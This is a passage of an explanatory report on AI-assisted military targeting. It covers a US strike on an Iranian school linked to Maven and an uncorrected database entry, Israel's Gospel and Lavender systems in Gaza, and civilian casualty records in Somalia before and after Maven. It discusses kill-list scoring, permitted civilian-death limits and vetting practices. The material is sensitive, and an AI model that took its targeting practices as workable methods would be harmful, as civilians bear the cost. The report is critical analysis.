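The Pentagon's investigators could settle many of these questions. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American, according to officials involved in the inquiry. But President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

A general from outside Centcom has led the investigation since March. The investigators gave their findings to Centcom in April, CNN reported, but an official said they needed more time to examine mistakes going back years. By early July the military had not ordered a further review of all available intelligence, which analysts almost always carry out soon after such a noteworthy strike. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June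 2025, when a similar assessment contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the director of the agency that produced it lost his job.

Centcom also gave only a few officers access to the investigators' interviews, even though commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used the information. If an unconnected database helped cause the strike, other staffs needed to know at once, whatever the government decided to tell the public.

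In October 2026, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon personnel that they planned to withhold the report until at least after the congressional elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described the report as nearly complete for several months, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft includes a similar requirement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since.

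The Pentagon was quicker after the Kabul strike. It admitted its mistake after 19 days and presented the inspector general's findings after about two months, but it did not discipline anyone.

### What would have failed without AI

The failure to find out who was in the building did not depend on AI. People left the database entry uncorrected and kept the 2019 note in a separate system, and either mistake could have led a headquarters working on paper to order the same strike. In a similar case in May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of an arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy's old address.

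The order for an overwhelming assault created the time pressure, but Maven may have made that order feasible. If the software saves as much staff time as Palantir claims, the administration might have had to delay the war or strike fewer targets on the first day without it. The school might still not have been safe, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy had a high priority and would probably have been on a shorter target list too. Reviewers had looked at the building several times in earlier years without correcting its entry, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new evidence.

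There is less evidence on whether anyone could have refused. No official has described a person who objected to this particular target, perhaps because nobody who reviewed it knew of a reason to object. The analyst who did know could not withdraw the building as a target through the tool that recorded the analyst's remarks. A civilian harm specialist was the most obvious person to ask about the surroundings, and the decision to exclude that team was unrelated to AI. If the account of ignored warnings is accurate, people did raise concerns about the data, and senior commanders overruled them.

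The mistaken belief that Maven would flag stale data is the only failure in the officials' account that could not have happened without the software. But staff can place the same unfounded trust in another department, as they may have done in Belgrade. Nobody yet knows how much difference the belief about Maven made. An officer who expected no warning from it might have opened a recent image or trusted the old entry anyway. If the investigators asked the reviewers what they would have done without that belief, the answers would be among the most useful parts of the unpublished report.

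AI did not prevent the United States from holding someone accountable either. In March, Karen Gibson, a retired general and former director of intelligence at Centcom, told a panel in Washington that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. By mid-October, the Pentagon had not publicly named a commander as responsible.

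## Reports on Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to find new targets after their prewar list ran low. People who took part in the targeting describe three separate decisions: how to find targets, how much proof to require, and how many civilian deaths to accept. Most of them spoke anonymously, partly because it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval. They broadly agree on how many civilian deaths commanders accepted, but disagree about how carefully staff checked the software's proposals. The IDF denies some of their claims.

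### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites for attack, while Lavender rates people. In a public statement on 2 November 2023, the IDF said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the IDF used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of May 2021.

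At the end of November, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the system, drawing on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call carried out the interviews. One interviewee who had worked in the army's targets division said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

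Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, gives the most technical detail. It describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that analyze intercepted messages, satellite images, drone footage and social media. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst is supposed to vet each proposed target before a senior officer adds it to the target bank, the database of approved targets.

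Lavender became public through +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relied on six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. According to the officers, Lavender compared almost everyone in Gaza with known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Three people confirmed the scoring to The Washington Post. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, and so could changing phones or addresses often, which many civilians do in a war. Officers passed the names to tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when a person came home.

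The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank in Washington, identified a weakness in the Gospel's training data after the 2021 war. Analysts had thrown away the intelligence on things they examined and decided not to treat as targets, so the software had few examples of what not to target. The institute's vice-president said he hoped the IDF had since corrected this.

Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined a tool that tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. In 2026, the newspaper Haaretz obtained internal documents describing a system on Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets in flight.

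In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. A spokesman called Lavender a "mere database" for cross-checking existing information and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. Space War argues in response that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets.

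The denial is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reported his claim that in 2021 AI had identified commanders of Hamas missile units. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he said that staff rank the results and choose a threshold, and that people make the final decision. He may have been describing a program other than Lavender, but the IDF's denial was not limited to Lavender.

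### Where the figures come from

The Lavender article is the source of several widely repeated figures.

| Reported figure | Who gave it | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists |
| About 10% of the people marked were errors | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred names | An analyst must independently verify every target |
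| 20 seconds to review a person | One senior officer, "B.", about his own work | The same |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter | Two officers, one for each number | It weighs expected harm against military advantage for each target |
| More than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander | The same two officers, for several occasions | It does not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

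The extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre shows that the Guardian's article used the same six testimonies, so the article does not independently confirm them. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts.

In December 2024, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) provided much stronger evidence on some points. It drew on interviews by New York Times reporters with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters also verified military orders with officers who knew their contents.

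The number of people the program marked peaked at 37,000. B. told +972 Magazine that the number changed constantly because it depended on where staff set the cut-off. Nobody has published how many of the marked people the air force then attacked.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. A check of several hundred names is enough to measure an error rate to within a few percentage points, but the reviewers' standard for a correct result is less clear. The officers said the check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Reviewers who used the term "Hamas operative" equally loosely would have counted a civil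 defence worker as correctly identified.

The rate probably also rose when staff lowered the cut-off. B. said they did this on days when they ran short of targets, and that the program sometimes returned "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

The 20 seconds covered only the step in which B. listened to check that the person was a man. Someone else still had to consider the expected civilian deaths. Other officers confirmed that listening for a man was the only human check on the identity of junior targets, and a person told The Washington Post that the same was true "at certain times". But the newspaper also reported that vetting a proposal from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Although the 20-second figure is good evidence of how one senior officer worked, it is poor evidence of how long checks took on average.

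The six officers also gave differing accounts of the timing. According to the article, commanders approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one source said the tracking programs began covering everyone on the lists a few weeks after that. Another officer, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If E. is right, much of that bombing came before the approval, and Lavender mattered less than the article suggests.

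### Rules that changed on the first day

Some people argue that permissive rules set by commanders explain the death toll better than the software does, and the order of events supports them. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians each time. This was two weeks before commanders reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender, so the program's long lists cannot have prompted the order.

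Kingsley lists four levels of permitted risk in Israeli protocols: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit seldom reached ten. On 7 October the highest level became the standard. The IDF acknowledged its rules had changed, but said it had followed the law in a war unlike any other, against an enemy that hides among civilians and in tunnels.

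Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, was a target under both the old rules and the new ones. In 2014 the Israeli air force telephoned two of his neighbours and fired a small warning projectile at the roof before bombing his home, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 it bombed his siblings' house without warning while he was visiting. His brother said the bomb weighed a ton and killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family. Israeli intelligence had known who he was for at least nine years, so his status was not in doubt.

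The number of targets in each campaign also shows that commanders could set a high pace without the new software. The totals below come from +972 Magazine, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

| Period | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
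| 2023, first 5 days | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The IDF hit fewer targets a day in 2021, when it first used the new system in a war, than in 2012. In 2023 it struck fastest in the first five days, while the air force was still working through a prewar target bank that the software had helped to fill. Half of the targets in those five days were "power targets", such as residential towers and government offices. Intelligence sources said attacks on such buildings aimed to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

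In 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value, according to intelligence officers who served in those wars. In 2023, two people told The Washington Post, AI refilled the target bank so quickly that the bombing could continue without a break. Allowing up to 20 civilian deaths per strike does far more harm over thousands of strikes than over a few dozen. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender article, told Democracy Now! that the programs, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, wiped out whole families.

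Accurate identification may do little to protect people near the target, as when Israel killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander, in a strike in late October 2023. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* reports that Israeli intelligence located him with a new AI tool for analysing audio. The strike also killed at least 125 other people, according to an Airwars estimate cited by Kingsley. Israeli officers said he was one of a handful of leaders for whom senior generals, or sometimes politicians, approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians.

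The Algemeiner's opinion piece *Legally Blind* (2025) objects that the New York Times acknowledged that Israel complied with the law of war, but the Times's main article reports this only as the Israeli government's position. The reporters note that the law is vague about how many deaths are excessive, which leaves officers much discretion. A fixed limit of 20 civilians for any fighter is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires officers to weigh each attack. The IDF says its officers did weigh each one, while an officer who worked in a targeting room told +972 Magazine that "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

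### How much proof officers needed

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a proposed target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. For people whom Lavender had marked, the rule required two pieces of intelligence from humans. According to two people who spoke to The Washington Post, the IDF cut this requirement to one piece at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

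Kingsley found that practice differed from unit to unit, which at least eight officers confirmed. Some units treated a man as a militant only if they overheard him discussing his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units it was enough that Lavender listed him. The IDF denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Kingsley's finding corrects the earlier picture of a single rule for the whole army and weakens the IDF's general assurance that officers always verified the results.

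Strikes based on weak evidence can kill the wrong person even under a strict limit on civilian deaths. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones, because a militant might give his phone to a son or an older brother. Checking for a male voice could not detect this change of user. Six officers told the New York Times that the databases sometimes contained outdated information, which made such mistakes more likely.

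Senior commanders were poorly placed to notice weak evidence. A former senior official told the Post that reports to them did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's, although analysts could open the underlying data. An internal audit had found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer, and some of the software failed to interpret Arabic slang. A commander who did not know where a finding came from could not allow for these weaknesses.

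### Estimating who was inside

A limit of 20 deaths protects civilians only if the staff know roughly how many people are in the building. In 2023, a source told +972 Magazine that the army knew exactly how much collateral damage to expect in every home. Later accounts contradict this. B. said that in the first week officers often couldn't tell whether people were at home.

According to 17 soldiers and officials interviewed for Kingsley, intelligence officers routinely used a simple model to estimate how many people remained in a building. The IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks, and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that people had left a given building at the same rate as the rest of its sector. If 40 people lived in a building before the war and 90 per cent of the sector's residents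 seemed to have gone, the officers would estimate that four remained. Just Security calls the method unprecedented and severely limited.

The model fails to estimate civilian numbers accurately when people shelter together or have no electricity for their phones. On 16 November 2023 the IDF aimed at a tunnel on the edge of Gaza City and hit the Malaka family's house. Sixteen relatives had lived there before the war, and dozens more had since moved in. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside and at least 42 dead. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the model would have predicted only a handful of civilians. Gaza's phone network had also failed several hours before the strike.

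This method does not depend on advanced AI. A careful officer who followed the rules could have approved that strike under a limit of five. Officers could check more rigorously, such as by tracing the phones of everyone known to have lived in a building, but this could take more than an hour, and they often lacked the time when the target was a low-ranking militant. Estimates also went out of date. In one strike on a money changer, officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier. He had already left, and the bomb killed two women.

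### Pressure for more targets

Fast nomination strained both the checks and the limits because commanders wanted to attack the people on the list immediately. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock. If all of them had done nothing but vet names for 12 hours a day, a list of 37,000 would have taken about 51 days at five hours a name, the longest time reported. It would have taken a little over six hours at three minutes a name, and about 40 minutes at B.'s 20 seconds. Careful vetting was therefore possible in principle, but commanders would have had to wait weeks before attacking most of the people on the list.

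A shortage of time also does not fully explain the shortest reviews. B. did "dozens" of checks a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. He said officers had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so after they found that the program was usually right. Another officer told +972 Magazine that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. A faster computer would not have changed these judgements about how much a mistake matters.

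The demand for strikes also created pressure to lower the cut-off score. "They really shouted at us," B. said of the calls for more targets. When the number of attacks fell, another officer decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a tracking system, and later thought this had been a serious decision for someone of his rank to make. Five officers told the New York Times that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day.

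Limits on civilian deaths slowed the attacks too. According to B., commanders lowered the limit for a strike on a junior militant from 15 to five after the first week, which made it hard to attack anyone whose whole family was at home. They later raised it again. A staff with thousands of approved names and few permitted strikes has a reason to ask for a higher limit, though B. did not say that commanders raised it to keep up the pace. But having a fixed limit saved time, because nobody had to weigh each target separately.

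A long target list could in theory have made officers more restrained, because an officer with thousands of alternatives loses little by rejecting a strike on a crowded house. "C.", one of the six officers, said that his colleagues did not care if an attack fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. The IDF could have used this abundance to choose the targets that endangered the fewest civilians. It argues that its tools have reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, also expects faster targeting to shorten wars and so reduce casualties. Testing either claim would require the IDF's records of what the software proposed and what officers rejected.

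The IDF later tightened the limits, but no one reported that it had stopped using the software. Kingsley reports that from 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. The IDF's use of bombs and other munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May. Stricter rules may explain only part of the fall, since the IDF was also saving ammunition and had already destroyed many of the homes on its lists.

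### Doubts and warnings

Not all the insiders condemn the software. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he told +972 Magazine. "And that made it easier." His view resembles Ronald Arkin's argument that machines could be safer because they feel no anger. But angry people still set the limits. Several of the officers described an atmosphere of revenge, and five senior officers told the New York Times that the mood was "harbu darbu", an expression for attacking an enemy without restraint.

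The six officers describe doubts far more often than refusals. One was troubled by the loose definition of a Hamas operative in the training data. B. felt a strike that officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians crossed a red line. He later decided to speak to journalists, partly because he thought the killing would drive more people to join Hamas.

Some people objected through official channels. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues in November and December 2023 to use drones more often to look for civilians, but according to internal assessments that Kingsley cites, their advice led to little or no action for at least several weeks. Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned that the model for counting residents was producing catastrophically imprecise estimates.

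Junior analysts in Unit 8200 had once been able to go over their superiors' heads and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post that the emphasis on technology eroded this "culture of warning". Under Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI. The former leaders were mainly explaining why Israel failed to foresee the 7 October attack. But an analyst who doubted a target would have needed the same access to senior commanders, and some of the people who knew enough Arabic to question the software had gone.

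### Inquiries and prosecutions

Kingsley reports that by late December 2024, the IDF was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign. They had overseen a drone strike that killed several foreign aid workers whom they mistook for militants. A panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes, but prosecutors had charged no one. Sariel had announced that he would step down over the failure to foresee the Hamas attack, not the choice of targets. No prosecution over the use of the Gospel or Lavender appears to have followed.

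International courts have come closer to the subject but have not settled it. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about bombing, but that court rules on the responsibility of states. The International Criminal Court, which can convict individuals, including military officers, issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. Its public summary of the warrants mostly concerns the denial of food, water and medicine to Gaza's population.

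In September 2025, Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to some of its cloud services after the Guardian reported that the unit had used phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance to identify bombing targets.

For much of the air campaign, strikes that followed the rules may be harder to prosecute than strikes made by mistake. An officer who approved a strike with 15 expected deaths can point to the order of 7 October, and the generals who issued that order can reply that each officer still had to judge whether the strike was lawful. A prosecutor would also need to know how many people each strike killed. Eleven officers told the New York Times that the IDF rarely tried to count the civilian dead, even when it reviewed a strike.

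## Civilian casualty records before and after AI was introduced

When armed forces do not count the civilians they kill, outside organisations try to count them from local reports. Airwars has such a record for US strikes in Somalia going back to 2007, so it covers the years before and after American forces began using AI there. In principle, it could show whether the software changed how many civilians died.

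### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven's image-recognition algorithms arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi's investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compared the two years on either side of that date. The counts below come from that article, as reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

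| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the higher number of deaths per strike.

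The increase in risk per strike, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), could be chance. With numbers this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. Average deaths per strike are even less stable, because a few attacks can account for most of the dead. In Yemen in 2025, Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in a US campaign of more than 1,000 strikes. The Pentagon accepts that two of those attacks killed 148 people, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

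Shabibi writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The headline on the Airwars version, that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", is easy to read as a causal claim. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but these figures are not evidence that it increased harm either.

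### What else changed in 2017

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded US special operations forces in Africa, said in The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically", and that strikes went ahead that would not have before. US forces carried out 14 strikes in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

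The looser rules could explain both why there were more strikes and why each one was more dangerous. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Shabibi mentions all of these changes and adds that a program meant to find targets faster would also be expected to increase the number of strikes. Both explanations can be true, since software can supply targets that the old rules would have excluded.

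The "before" period also includes nine months under the new rules, so it does not show how dangerous strikes were under the old ones. And the Pentagon did not pick Somalia at random. Shabibi reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. If the military tried out software where it worried least about mistakes, high casualties there may reflect that attitude as much as the software.

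Even the armed forces may not know which strikes used AI. One night in February 2024, US forces carried out 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and an official later said that Maven had been used to help choose targets. A strike in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, the military accepted that it had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence, but said it could not tell whether that strike had involved Maven. If nobody recorded whether the software was used, declassifying the files would not reveal it.

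### How a local report becomes a number

Airwars' *Casualty Recording* explains that staff search local-language media and social media every day for allegations of civilian harm, then collect whatever else they can find about each incident. They grade the evidence and give a range for the number of deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives these totals for almost 19 years of US operations.

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
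|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The attacker accepts responsibility, or two or more credible sources report harm near a likely or confirmed strike | 37 | 91–167 |
| Weak | One source | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or somebody else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

A researcher will therefore report a minimum of 91 deaths if they accept only the best-supported incidents, or 244 if they include every allegation. The two minimums in the Maven comparison total 104 deaths in four years, more than the 91 that Airwars rates fair or confirmed for the whole campaign. Unless Airwars has since revised its records, the comparison must include some weak or contested reports. Such reports may have become more common after 2017 simply because more Somalis were posting about strikes, or because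 more journalists were looking for those posts.

The organisation keeping the Somalia records also changed. Airwars took them over in spring 2019 from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, then spent nine months adding hundreds of local sources and looking more closely at ground operations. The estimate of civilians killed since 2007 rose from 10–58 to 71–139, according to Airwars (2020). Airwars could follow strikes as they happened from mid-2019, but it had to research the 2016 strikes years afterwards, when witnesses' posts might have disappeared. Any missing posts would make the earlier period look safer than it was.

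Recorders elsewhere use different rules. The Yemen Data Project enters the lowest reported number unless human rights groups on the ground have verified another figure. This guards against exaggeration but probably produces totals that are too low. Either method can be used to compare casualties over time, as long as the recorder uses it consistently.

### Why military counts are usually lower

US Africa Command (AFRICOM) claimed in 2019 that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. In the same year it admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed a woman and a child, whom it had originally counted among five dead "terrorists". The United States has since raised the number of civilian deaths it acknowledges in Somalia to five.

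Part of the gap comes from how the military investigates. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School found that AFRICOM had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. The command told The Intercept that it could not reach areas held by the armed group al-Shabaab and had other ways to assess the reports. It considered two of 14 allegations from Somalia in 2018 credible, according to an internal document obtained by The Intercept (2019).

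The two sides also classify the dead differently. Bolduc said that US forces treated any man of military age as a legitimate target if they saw him with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area they considered supportive of the group. AFRICOM would count a farmer killed in those circumstances as a militant, while his village would count him as a civilian.

Military records are better than local ones in some respects, because AFRICOM knows where its aircraft were and has the video. AFRICOM told Airwars that it had no part in 21 alleged US actions in 2019. If Airwars still counts all of these among the 153 strikes after Maven's arrival, about one in seven of those strikes may not have been American. But the denial does not cover the CIA, which also carries out strikes in Somalia and does not comment on them. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023)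 lists 329 likely US air strikes, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245.

Strikes have since become harder to attribute. In November 2026 a bomb killed two men in northern Somalia. A relative said they were collecting frankincense. AFRICOM denied carrying out the strike, and fragments appeared to be from a Chinese-made bomb of a type that the United Arab Emirates has reportedly bought. Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, cites officials in the region who said the US and the UAE share targeting information. American software could therefore contribute to a strike that is not in American records.

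Military and independent counts of civilian deaths can agree closely once the military accepts that an incident happened. For an attack on the Yemeni port of Ras Isa in 2025, the Pentagon accepted 80 civilian deaths and Airwars had counted at least 84. For a strike on a house in Sanaa, the Pentagon's figure of five was higher than Airwars' three or four. But the Pentagon accepted only three incidents in that campaign, whereas Airwars documented at least 30, so most of the disagreement is about which incidents to count. This comparison is no longer possible for new strikes in Somalia. AFRICOM no longer publishes casualty estimates or assessments of civilian harm, although it announced at least 104 strikes there between January and November 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

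### A comparison that could isolate the software

To measure Maven's effect, a researcher would need to compare strikes made with and without it in the same period, under the same rules and against similar targets. Suppose some American units in Somalia had received Maven in December 2017 and others a year later. If deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52 in the units with Maven and from 0.39 to 0.60 in those without it, Maven would appear to have prevented 0.08 deaths per strike, even though the rate rose in both groups. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 in the units without Maven, it would appear to have added 0.13 deaths per strike. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that without Maven the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

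The researcher would also need to know what the software did in each case, for example whether it found a vehicle that nobody had noticed, as Maven reportedly did at Barisha, or displayed a target that analysts had already chosen. The files should also include rejected proposals, because a program might protect civilians mainly by giving reviewers a reason to reject a proposal.

The campaign in Somalia would be too small for such a study, which would need nearly 700 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from one harmful strike in seven to one in five. A larger campaign could provide enough strikes. An armed force could also assign some uses of software at random. For example, it could run an additional automated search for signs of civilians on a randomly chosen half of its proposed targets and use only the usual checks on the rest.

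Faster targeting can raise total deaths even if deaths per strike fall, so the rate alone would not be enough to measure harm. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, considers a higher total the more profound risk. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software partly removes that limit. Shereshevsky notes that the argument is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether a state fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

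### Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military had used its target-generating software since at least 2021, so the record of the current war in Gaza includes no period before AI. Comparing the war with earlier ones would mix the software's effect with those of a longer campaign, different aims and the higher limits on civilian deaths that commanders set on the first day. The total number of deaths is also a poor measure because Gaza's health ministry, the usual source, does not separate civilians from fighters.

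Records of individual incidents are more useful but far from complete. Airwars had identified more than 15,000 incidents of civilian harm since 7 October 2023 and published just over 1,000 of them, according to CIPS's *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth* (2026). Even a complete archive would not show which program, if any, proposed each target.

A better comparison may be possible between Israeli military units that relied on Lavender's listing alone and those that required separate evidence. If they attacked similar people in similar places, the difference in how many victims were wrongly identified would show the harm done by relying on the program. Only the Israeli military has the records to attempt this comparison.

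Hudson (2026), in the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500 and writes that the Maven software supported almost all of them. If so, there are hardly any strikes without Maven to compare them with. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm teams before the war, which could have raised civilian casualties with or without AI.

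The published totals are also unsuited to this comparison. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* gives at least 1,332 Iranian civilians killed by 6 March 2026, including the dead at the Minab school, and cites a report that US forces had attacked more than 3,000 targets with intelligence gathered by Claude. These figures give 0.44 deaths per target, between the two rates for Somalia, but the ratio means little because the article does not give the source of the death toll or separate American strikes from Israeli ones. Airwars later released findings on 1,000 incidents of harm in 14 countries during the 40-day war, but this total also combines attacks by different forces.

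"Supported" covers many uses, however, so the campaign could still yield evidence. The Pentagon could compare civilian deaths from strikes on targets that Maven proposed with deaths from strikes on targets that staff had merely loaded into it from old database entries, as they apparently did with the Minab school. More than 13,000 strikes would be enough to detect fairly small differences, provided that someone recorded where each target came from and investigated who died.

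### Claims that AI protects civilians

When asked about the Somalia findings, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence, to avoiding wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reply, as Bot Mutiny reports it, includes no data. Casualty records cannot test the claims about deterrence and avoiding wars, because a war that was avoided has no casualties to record. Testing whether AI protects civilians or endangers them requires comparing civilian casualties before and after it was introduced, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published such a comparison.

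The Israeli military's statement that its tools have reduced civilian harm has the same weakness. The military has its pre-strike estimates and records of rejected targets, but its own officers say it rarely counted the dead after a strike, so it may not know whether the estimates were right.

Palantir could more easily support a narrower claim about one function of Maven, which it added after the Minab strike to flag inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon could publish how many targets staff withdrew after the function flagged a problem, how many of those turned out to be civilian, and how many mistakes the function missed. Those figures would be the first public data on whether one part of Maven saves lives, though they would not show whether the whole system does.

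## What laws and policies require of the person who approves a strike

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The duty is the same whether a scout or a program identified the target. But the article does not specify how long an officer must spend on a target, how many sources he needs, or what he must know about the software. Since 2012 governments have written several texts on autonomy and AI in war that could have settled these details, but most deal with weapons that choose their own targets and leave out software that proposes targets to an officer.

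### Two American texts

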